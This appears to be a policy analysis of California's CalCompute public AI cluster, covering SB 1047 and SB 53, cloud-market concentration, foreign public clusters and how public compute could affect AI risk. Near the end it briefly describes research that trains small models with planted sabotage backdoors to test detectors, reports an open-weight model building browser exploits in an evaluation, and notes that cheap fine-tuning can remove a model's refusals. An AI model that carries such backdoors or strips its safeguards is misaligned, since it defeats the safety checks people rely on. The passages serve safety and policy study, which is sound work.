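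The new cost threshold of $100 million gave smaller developers more protection. The bill based the cost of a training run on the average market price of cloud computing, not on what the developer had paid. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 FLOP would eventually have cost less than $100 million and no longer been covered by the law. But free computing from the state would not have helped anyone avoid the safety duties, since a startup that used $150 million worth of CalCompute's time for free would still have crossed the threshold.

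SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves the main duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or ban the release of a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

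Developers below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each frontier model, such as its intended uses. A startup with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model on donated public computing power and have only these lighter duties. SB 1047's cost test would have covered the same startup. The legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation.

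### Who is renting the machines?

Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their large customers. Operators would have had to record each customer's identity, purpose, payment method and contact details, along with the internet addresses they used and the time of each visit. Wiener said the aim was to help stop misuse by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries.

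Operators' duty to assess customers fared better in the amendments than the pricing rule did. The first text required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, which was odd because the duty was triggered by enough computing power to train one. The final bill changed the word to "train" and replaced a yearly check with one each time a customer used that much computing power. It also required operators to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models.

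The duty on cloud operators was a fairly weak safeguard. An operator had to keep its records for seven years and hand them over if the Attorney General asked, but it did not have to report a suspicious customer or turn one away. A customer could also split a training run between two cloud companies so that neither handled enough of it to trigger the duty, although this is technically harder than using one. The penalty for a first violation was at most $50,000, which is 0.05 percent of a $100 million rental.

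It was also unclear when operators had to start checking. The final bill covered some models that developers made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, with a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. At full theoretical speed, the smallest cluster under the bill would pass that computing threshold in about three and a half days. Perhaps operators had to start checking at this lower level, but the bill did not say.

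The duty also created a problem for competition. A startup that wanted to train a rival to Google's models on Google's machines would have had to tell Google who it was and what it was planning. Section 22604 put no limit on how Google could use that information. The pricing rule would have offered some protection, because it banned "noncompetitive activity" in granting access. Legislators deleted that rule but kept the duty, so the startup would have had to rely on its contract and on other laws. In practice the loss may have been modest, since a cloud company already knows roughly how much each customer is renting.

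SB 53 has no customer-identification duty at all.

### Did the rules apply to CalCompute itself?

The duties on clusters applied to "a person that operates a computing cluster". Both versions of SB 1047 defined "person" with a list that included individuals, firms, corporations and committees, and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization" or a group of persons acting in concert. The word "other" suggests that everything before it is nongovernmental too. On that reading, a state department was not a person, so if the Department of Technology had run CalCompute, it would not have had to identify its customers or maintain the ability to shut down their machines, even if the cluster had been as large as Amazon's.

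It is less clear whether the definition covers the University of California. The university's governing board, the Regents, is legally a corporation, and "corporation" is on the list. But the university is also a public institution, and the end of the definition suggests that such institutions are not covered. Exclusion seems more likely, though a court could have ruled either way. The legislature kept this definition when it rewrote much of the bill, even after making the university the preferred host.

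Whether the duties applied would also have depended on who ran the machines from day to day. A company hired by the state or the university to operate the cluster would clearly have counted as a person under the bill, so it would have owed the duties.

The original pricing rule would have forbidden special discounts for startups, because a low price had to be open to every buyer of the same amount, and the March 2024 exception did not mention startups. CalCompute would have been exempt as long as a state department ran it, so it could have offered the discounts. If a contractor had run it, the rule might have blocked them, even though they were one of the cluster's purposes. Deleting the rule from the bill removed this conflict.

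Any gap in the safety rules was limited to the cluster. The state would have had no obligation to check who a startup was, but a startup that trained a covered model on CalCompute would still have owed the same safety duties as any other developer. If the university itself had trained such a model, it would again have been unclear whether it counted as a "person", because the bill defined a developer as a person too.

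The question might never have come up in practice, because the bill's threshold for a computing cluster was so high. A leading AI chip in 2024 could perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At lower precision, which the definition did not exclude, half that number or fewer would have been enough. Either figure is far more than the 68 chips that Stanford's language researchers had. A cluster of a few thousand chips would have been exempt whoever ran it.

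SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators, so CalCompute has none. The bill also leaves "person" undefined, which could matter if the university ever trained its own frontier model. If the university counted as a person, it would then be a "large frontier developer", because its hospitals alone take in far more than $500 million a year.

SB 53 does not require the consortium to propose customer checks for CalCompute, but the consortium could still do so, since its report must recommend how to decide who gets to use the cluster.

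## Would a public cluster weaken the large cloud companies?

A public cluster of the size governments have paid for so far would hardly affect the large cloud companies. In 2024 New York announced a $400 million public computing project for its universities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together now spend that much on buildings and equipment about every six hours. Public clusters have given thousands of researchers computing power they would have struggled to get elsewhere, and more people apply than the clusters can serve. But few of those researchers had much money to spend with the cloud companies.

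### Do three companies dominate?

Chips are the bottom layer of AI's supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that other companies can buy, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Google works in every layer except manufacturing. It designs its own chips, rents them out, trains models and builds those models into its search engine.

The advocates' claim that three companies dominate holds up fairly well in the cloud layer. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group (cited in Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba came next with 4 percent each.

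The combined market share of the three largest cloud companies has barely changed. It was 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The 2026 figures add up to 61 percent again. The whole market grew by 55 percent in a year, to $168 billion a quarter, so the three companies' sales rose by roughly half even though their share fell slightly.

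Newer companies have taken some of the growth. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave and Anthropic each had 2 percent of the market, and SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had 3 percent. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that some would merge.

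Companies can enter the cloud business, provided they can raise billions of dollars. Some of these new companies may also supply the large cloud companies. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because of delays in capacity it was getting from third parties.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results, so that a complete monopoly scores 10,000. The shares that Haranas lists give a score of about 1,360, which is within the 1,000 to 1,800 range that American competition authorities call moderately concentrated. They call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The score would be higher if it covered only the companies that a Californian startup would consider, which probably don't include Alibaba or China Mobile. Concentration can also differ between countries. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded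 in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British cloud spending, and those two shares alone would bring the score to at least 1,800.

None of these figures covers AI alone. Synergy counts spending on cloud services in general, including those that run websites and databases, and leaves out machines that companies use for their own purposes. Meta plans to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, but it isn't on Haranas's list.

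In model development, the clearest divide is between companies and universities. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia. No single company dominates at the frontier, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete. Applications are the easiest layer to enter, because a small company can rent someone else's model and build a product on it.

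High market shares also don't prove that the cloud companies overcharge. A company that exploits its market power usually holds back supply to keep prices up, but these companies are adding capacity as fast as they can. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Over the previous year, Amazon invested so heavily that it spent $42.4 billion more cash than its business brought in. In a shortage like this, computing would be expensive even if hundreds of companies sold it.

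Natalie Foster saw the same spending as a threat, writing in CalMatters that the biggest companies were spending billions "to entrench their advantage in compute". Both views could be correct, since new data centers relieve the shortage and make it harder for rivals to catch up.

### How large are the public clusters?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' own forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion and Microsoft $170 billion. The total is about $590 billion, or $67 million an hour. The table shows how long the three companies would take to spend an amount equal to each public project's budget, with pounds converted at $1.33.

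| Public project | Money | Time for the three companies to spend as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empire AI (New York), as announced | $400 million | 6 hours |
| Empire AI, by August 2026 | Over $500 million | About 7.5 hours |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | About 4.5 hours |
| All UK public compute until 2030 | Up to £2 billion | About 40 hours |

The UK total comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, and also covers a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

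The comparison overstates what the companies spend on cloud computing because Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. But the public budgets cover several years, while the companies' budgets cover only one.

Comparing the number of chips gives a similar result. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, Amazon would take about 21 hours to install as many chips as Isambard-AI contains, although some of Amazon's chips may be less powerful.

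### What have the public clusters delivered?

New York's Empire AI is the American project most similar to CalCompute. Its *Who We Are* says that "big tech companies are cornering the market" in AI computing resources, much as Foster did. The consortium opened its first machine, Alpha, in October 2024 with a gift from the Simons Foundation, a private research charity. Alpha has 192 Nvidia chips, according to RPI's *Empire AI*.

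Empire AI announced that Alpha was running at maximum capacity in less than a year, with 85 projects and more than 250 researchers. By December 2025 the number of researchers had passed 500, according to HR&A Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025). That is fewer than two chips for every five researchers.

A $40 million successor, Beta, came fully online in August 2026 with 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models. More than 300 projects were already waiting to use it, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). The full-scale facility is due at the end of 2027, so most of the $500 million has probably not produced any computing power yet. Empire AI serves academics at ten member institutions and offers no access to the startups and community groups that CalCompute's backers wanted to help.

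The federal program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has spread further with less hardware of its own. It began as a pilot in January 2024, matching researchers with machines and services that government agencies and companies contributed. An early estimate in CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the combined capacity at roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the best available. That is about 4 percent of the capacity at which SB 1047 would have treated linked machines as a computing cluster. By September 2026, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

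The program is becoming permanent, but little of the new federal money will buy chips. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center to coordinate the providers, run a website for applications and support users. It also offered about $100 million for regional hubs. Under NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), the hub money can pay for support staff, teaching and coordination, but not for computers or cloud services, which each region has to find itself. Even if California won a hub award, it would need other money for CalCompute's machines.

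Britain has gone furthest in owning machines and opening them to companies. Its largest public AI cluster, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that the cluster supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call for applications drew more requests than it could meet. One team used cameras around a herd of 200 cows to train models that spot lameness and udder infections early, work that a cloud company probably wouldn't fund.

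Even Isambard-AI has little capacity per project. If it had run nonstop all year and its managers had divided the time equally, each of the 1,000 projects would have had five or six chips. The managers can instead give more time to fewer projects. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, where one GPU hour is an hour on a single AI chip. But 34 projects of that size would use all of the machine's time for a year.

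These figures come mostly from the organizations that run or fund the clusters, and they count users rather than discoveries. They are good evidence of unmet demand, but much weaker evidence of whether the research was worth the money. They don't show whether any cloud company lowered its prices.

### Scale, price and eligibility

The table shows what a public cluster would need for each of the ways it could change the market.

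| What the cluster would do | Scale | Price | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve people priced out of the market | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Free or nearly free | Researchers and nonprofits, by application |
| Push down private prices | Billions of dollars in yearly sales | Close to cost | Any paying customer |
| Help new companies enter | Large blocks of time for months or years | Below the market price | Startups, with limits on subsidy |
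| Train people outside the companies | Modest, plus teachers and support staff | Free | Students and community groups |

The case for serving people who have been priced out is strong. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four AI chips at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. NAIRR's first open call drew more than 150 requests. A comment quoted in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) describes a research group with barely enough computing power "to train the smallest models".

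Free computing has to be rationed, and users learn to exploit the rules. For *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of how British public clusters allocate their time, researchers asked seven organizations about users who request more time than a job needs or split up their jobs for strategic reasons. Even a small charge would discourage waste, but it would shut out some researchers who have no budget.

A public cluster would have to be much larger to push down private prices. A 1 percent share of the world market, about what IBM has, would mean selling about $6.7 billion of computing a year at current rates, more than 13 times the total Empire AI has raised. A smaller cluster could affect prices in a narrower market, such as computing for Californian universities, but the cloud companies would lose little by cutting prices there.

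The current chip shortage makes it harder for a public cluster to weaken the large cloud companies. If Microsoft has more customers than its chips can serve, and a startup leaves for CalCompute, Microsoft can rent the freed machines to another customer, probably at the same price. A public competitor would have more influence if the AI boom faded and cloud companies had idle machines. But private prices would probably be falling then anyway, and legislators might ask why the state needed its own cluster.

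Britain gives small companies free computing time but limits how much of a project it will subsidize. Under UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route*, free computing can make up at most 45 percent of the cost of a small company's experimental development, and 25 percent for a large company. A small company with a £1 million project could therefore receive computing worth up to £450,000, but would have to find another way to cover the remaining £550,000 in salaries and other costs.

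NAIRR's terms suit researchers better than founders. According to a NAIRR Pilot presentation, users have to finish their work within 12 months, and companies may or may not be eligible. A startup whose computing supply depends on peer review usually can't promise investors that the supply will last until next year.

A startup that succeeds also has to run its model for customers day and night, for as long as they pay. Few operators of public clusters would want to provide that service, so the startup would probably move to a commercial cloud. CalCompute could then have made the market for models more competitive while bringing a new customer to a company like Amazon.

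Training people needs the least hardware. NAIRR had supported 5,000 students by the end of 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. Another research group that Antypas quotes was only beginning to use AI and needed "a lot of guidance", which more chips alone would not provide. Trained people may start companies or work for public agencies, but they may also go to Google, which can generally pay them more.

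### Buying from the companies it is meant to weaken

The sharpest critics of public computing shared its advocates' dislike of concentrated power. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's effects on society, urged the federal government to reconsider NAIRR. They expected it to license its infrastructure from the largest technology companies, which would strengthen those companies and make them harder to regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman later also argued that such licensing would strengthen the companies.

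They thought this was unavoidable in the short and medium term. They wrote that the companies supplied not only computing power but also software that shaped how researchers worked. After the pilot began, Sarah Myers West, one of AI Now's directors, renewed the criticism in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

The federal pilot has partly proved them right. It gave some users credits, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) helped manage, to spend on the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026).

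The companies also help distribute the resources. Independent reviewers judge the proposals, and then a committee with representatives from every provider matches the winners to machines, according to a guide by NAIRR Pilot (2025). Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners. This sensible protection suggests that some researchers do not want the companies to see their plans.

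According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, Google and IBM responded to the 2021 criticism by saying that no single company could monopolize NAIRR because several clouds would supply it. But AI Now and Data & Society had complained about a handful of companies, and dividing the contracts among those companies would not weaken them as a group.

Several supporters of NAIRR, three of them with appointments at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gave a better reply in an essay in The Hill. They proposed buying cloud credits in the short term while the government built public clouds for the long term. The temporary arrangement risks becoming permanent, because handing out credits is quicker than building a data center.

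The critics were also too pessimistic about ownership, as events since 2021 have shown. The University of Bristol built and runs Isambard-AI, and the University at Buffalo houses Empire AI's machines, so neither project had to rent machines from Amazon.

Yet Britain now plans to use commercial cloud services alongside its own machines to increase the AI Research Resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030, according to *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, a procurement notice from its science department, DSIT. In July 2026 the UK government's *Cloud access call* offered small firms up to £400,000 of credits per project to spend with approved commercial providers. Each applicant named the provider it preferred. If most choose the market leaders, public money will go to the companies that Foster wanted to challenge.

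Owning the machines still leaves a public program dependent on Nvidia. Both of Empire AI's machines and Isambard-AI use Nvidia chips, so a program justified by concentration in cloud computing has bought from a company with an even stronger position in chips. Public purchases are far too small to entrench Nvidia by themselves, just as they are too small to hurt Amazon. AI Now and Data & Society's argument is stronger on software, because a student who learns to program on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud has a reason to keep using them.

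A public cluster could buy chips from Nvidia's rivals. Dawn, a British cluster at the University of Cambridge, used 1,024 Intel chips, and AMD is among the partners named in the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. A challenger in the chip market needs early customers who will put up with unfamiliar hardware and help improve its software. An order for a few thousand chips could matter to such a company, so buying from it may be the most useful thing a modest public cluster could do for competition. Researchers would lose time, however, since code written for Nvidia chips often needs changes before it runs well on others.

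### Aging chips and scarce chips

Supporters of federal computing for researchers disagreed about whether the government should own the computers. John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford institute, said it would be "a huge mistake" to build a supercomputer center because it would be "obsolete within a few years". AI Now and Data & Society's comment cites his remark as evidence that NAIRR would end up relying on commercial clouds.

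Isambard-AI shows how much AI computing can grow while a public cluster is being built. The government confirmed the funding in late 2023 and regular users arrived in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university was justifiably proud of that speed, but the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that pace, it would have grown roughly sixteenfold between the funding decision and the opening. By then, Nvidia had also begun selling Blackwell, the generation of chips that New York chose for Beta.

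Britain plans to expand its cluster twentyfold by 2030. If computing power doubles every five months, a twentyfold increase takes less than two years, so the cluster would still fall further behind the leading companies.

Aging chips would defeat an attempt to match the large cloud companies. They matter much less for dementia research or teaching, because an old chip does the same arithmetic as it did when it was new. Buying in stages, as New York does, also reduces the risk of filling a whole building with one generation of hardware. California would still have to replace machines every few years, and a one-time gift or appropriation wouldn't pay for that. Renting from the cloud companies would avoid the need to replace machines but leave the program dependent on their prices.

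Free-market critics worry that a subsidized public cluster would take customers from commercial clouds. The essay in The Hill describes the alternative they prefer, in which technology companies give academics credits for commercial clouds. The worry about lost customers has little force for researchers without a cloud budget, but more for startups with venture capital, which could have paid.

When chips are scarce, each one that a state buys is one that a private cloud company, or perhaps a startup, can't have. Until manufacturers expand production, the public cluster mostly changes who gets computing power and does little to increase the total. Moving some chips from advertising to medical research may be well worth doing, but that argument for the cluster is about which uses deserve priority, and it would hold even in a perfectly competitive market.

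### Is more computing power the right goal?

AI Now and Data & Society also doubted that researchers needed more computing. They argued that the technology companies had steered universities toward research that uses enormous models and datasets, and that NAIRR would accept such work as the definition of AI research. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, to law, history and anthropology, and to community groups that document how AI systems affect people. They also objected to large models' energy consumption.

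This is a good reason not to assume that a bigger cluster is always better. Someone studying whether an algorithm treats welfare applicants fairly may need records much more than chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* likewise notes that some computing research still has fairly modest computing needs.

The argument is weaker against having any cluster at all. The long queues show that many researchers have work that needs more computing power, and a university that wants to check a company's claims about its model may need a lot of it. The disagreement is then about how much of the money should go to a cluster. California could settle it only by comparing what a cluster would achieve with what the same money would achieve as grants, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 requires that comparison.

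### Price rules, easier switching and antitrust

Regulation, such as the pricing rule deleted from SB 1047, can affect the cloud companies more directly than a small competitor can. During a shortage, though, such a rule would have to cover access to chips as well as prices. A cloud company could charge everyone the same price but let an AI developer it partly owns reserve the newest chips first, leaving a rival developer to wait months. Regulators would need to see who got which chips and when, which would require regular inspections and staff who understand the business.

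Another approach is interoperability, which means making different companies' services work together so that customers can move between them. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. This helps most when a customer has years of data and software with one provider. Training a model is often easier to move, especially between clouds that use the same Nvidia chips, which may be one reason CoreWeave grew so fast. Easier switching does little for customers if every provider is sold out.

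Antitrust law can go further, since a court can ban a practice or order a company to sell part of its business, but cases take years. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. A year later the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. By the time a comparable case over AI computing ended, several more generations of chips might have come out and the market might have different leaders. The government would also have to prove that a company had acted illegally, because American law does not forbid companies from being large.

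All three remedies mainly help people who can already pay for computing. A startup with $5 million to spend on it would benefit from an accurate price list, an easy way to leave its provider or a ruling against favoritism. A professor with four chips and no cloud budget would gain almost nothing from them, but could do a great deal with a few weeks on a machine like Isambard-AI.

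## Does public compute make dangerous AI less likely or more likely?

A public cluster as large as those governments have built so far would probably make dangerous AI slightly less likely, as long as its managers vetted the largest projects. It would be too small to train a leading model quickly enough to be useful, and most people who want to misuse AI can already do so cheaply without it. Safety researchers, however, are short of computing power. More of it would not give them access to AI companies' own models, so much of the independent testing that supporters hope for would still need the companies' permission.

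An experiment from November 2026 shows why people disagree about wider access. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, attack the Firefox web browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI could run this test without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download the model. Supporters of public compute want more outsiders to do this kind of work, but a criminal could follow the same steps.

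### How outsiders could make AI safer

The argument for wider access has six premises:

1. Companies will miss some dangers in their own models, or will have reasons not to look for them or talk about them.
2. Outside researchers could find some of those dangers, or ways to prevent them.
3. They need more computing power than they can afford.
4. A company that lends them computing power can set conditions or take it back.
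5. A public cluster would supply it without those conditions.
6. Someone with the power to act would act on the results.

Queues for public clusters show that computing power is in short supply. Ahmed and Wahed wrote in 2020 about the "de-democratisation" of AI research, and in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues warned that unequal access to compute threatened independent scrutiny. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which cites both, argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute can still study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced ones.

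With a few hundred chips, researchers could do a lot of useful work without any company's permission. For example, they can train a small model with a planted flaw, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions, and then test whether other researchers' methods detect it. To trust the result, they have to repeat the experiment with different flaws and training data. A professor with four chips can manage only a few of these runs. The main weakness of this research is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

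An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests why extra computing power for safety might be valuable. In the model, an AI company divides its chips among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model, so early research protects more than late research. In one scenario, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan says these figures follow from assumptions about risk and are not estimates of it.

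The company in Gan's model has to take chips for safety work from other uses. A public cluster would add new chips for that work, though not many. A company with a million chips that gave 5 percent of them to safety, the starting share in the model, would use 50,000, which is 25 times as many as a 2,000-chip cluster has. Its researchers could also study its newest models. Academics would therefore contribute most by doing work that companies neglect, or by checking work that companies would prefer to evaluate themselves.

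The last premise, that someone would act on the results, depends partly on the state's expertise. SB 53 relies on government bodies to check what companies disclose about their safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". CalCompute could help train people for that work. But the staff who run the cluster would mostly learn to maintain hardware and schedule jobs, so the state would also have to hire evaluators who can judge, for example, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. SB 53 does not require CalCompute to work with the officials who receive the companies' reports.

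Supporters also argue that it is dangerous for a few companies to hold so much power over AI, because they could abuse it or all make the same mistake. A small cluster would do little to reduce that power directly, but it could influence which questions researchers study. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organizations that control compute also control "the agenda of what is built and evaluated". By funding a few hundred projects, CalCompute could noticeably change what gets evaluated, though it would barely affect what gets built at the frontier.

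### How wider access could do harm

Some people worry that wider access will let more people build dangerous models. A public cluster would add to this danger only if it let a careless or malicious person train or alter a dangerous model, that person could not have done so otherwise, and the cluster's managers missed it.

Some advocates of regulation see a benefit in the present concentration of AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that oversight based on compute is a light burden because only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Officials can also get to know five companies much better than 500. But the number of large models is growing anyway. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects from past trends that there will be around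 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Another worry is that public money would speed up a race among AI developers. Developers who expect a rival to overtake them may skimp on safety, a problem researchers have modeled since at least 2016. If public compute strengthens the rivals, the leaders have another reason to hurry. Wiener's description of CalCompute fits this worry. An analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted his statement that startups and researchers would get the resources "needed to develop large-scale AI systems".

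The cluster could more plausibly add to the race through published research than through new competitors, since a startup with 2,000 borrowed chips is unlikely to threaten OpenAI. If academics discover a better training method on public machines and publish it, every company can use it immediately. Restricting the cluster to safety research would not entirely prevent this because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Still, the leading companies do so much research of their own that one public cluster would probably speed them up very little.

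The cluster could also become a target for attackers. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security around its model weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If one of the richest AI companies thinks its security needs work, a university machine with hundreds of users is unlikely to be safer.

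The risk from a break-in depends on what the cluster holds. Open-weight models are already public, so a thief would be more interested in a model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous to test defenses, or in secret weights that a company had lent for examination. Making the cluster more useful for serious testing would therefore also make it more attractive to thieves. An intruder might also steal only computing time and use it to attack someone else.

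### A training run on 2,000 chips

The smallest cluster that SB 1047 would have regulated, with about 100,000 leading chips, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. Suppose that California instead builds a cluster of 2,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. Assume that they reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and that the managers give the entire machine to one user and nothing ever breaks. The cluster then performs

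2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

It would need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or just under four years, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Britain's Isambard-AI would take about a year and a half on the same assumptions about the chips.

Some models from 2025 and 2026 would take even longer to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

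| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on the 2,000-chip cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest runs as of spring 2024 | 10^25 | 5 months |
| Threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53 | 10^26 | 4 years |
| Claude Fable 5, as Nesov supposed | 3 × 10^26 | 12 years |
| Grok 4, as Epoch AI estimated | 5 × 10^26 | 20 years |

The training compute figures for particular models are rough. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that half the models in one large dataset have no estimate. If the estimate for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, the cluster would need eight months to train it, not 20 years.

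The four-year figure is less reassuring in light of Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about its training runs. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used considerably less. The totals include later stages of training as well as the first. Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, but if one used 10^25 FLOP, the 2,000-chip cluster could do a run of that size in five months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

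Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies first spend heavily on experiments to find out which training methods work, so a university still could not build a Claude in five months. Suppose a user of the public cluster needed ten times as much computing overall as the final run took, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. A 10^25 FLOP run would then require 10^26 FLOP in total, which brings the time back to four years.

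The university would also lack the company's methods. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and it does not publish its best techniques. A team with the same chips but without those techniques would probably train a weaker model. That protection will fade as others discover or steal the methods.

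### What the four-year figure leaves out

Few people need to train a powerful model from scratch when they can download one and change it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word. Take an open-weight model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token, and retrain it on a billion tokens of new text:

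6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

The 2,000-chip cluster would finish the retraining in under four minutes, and a single chip would need about five days. This kind of retraining can teach a model about crop diseases or teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. SB 1047's threshold for retrained models was more than 100,000 times the computing power this retraining would use.

Further training can also make a model more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did almost equally well at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. After the later stages, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, Radar Digital reports. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that during reinforcement learning, a later stage, models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing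 code. Someone who starts with a good open-weight model could therefore add a lot to it, though the scores don't measure how much computing the gains took.

A cluster can also run models without training them. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and it usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. At only 10 percent of their theoretical speed, the 2,000 chips could produce about 3.3 million tokens a second with the same 30-billion-parameter model, enough for some 67,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Those copies could search California's water systems for weaknesses, either for engineers to repair or for an attacker to exploit. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so estimates based on raw computing power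 alone will tend to understate what a cluster can do.

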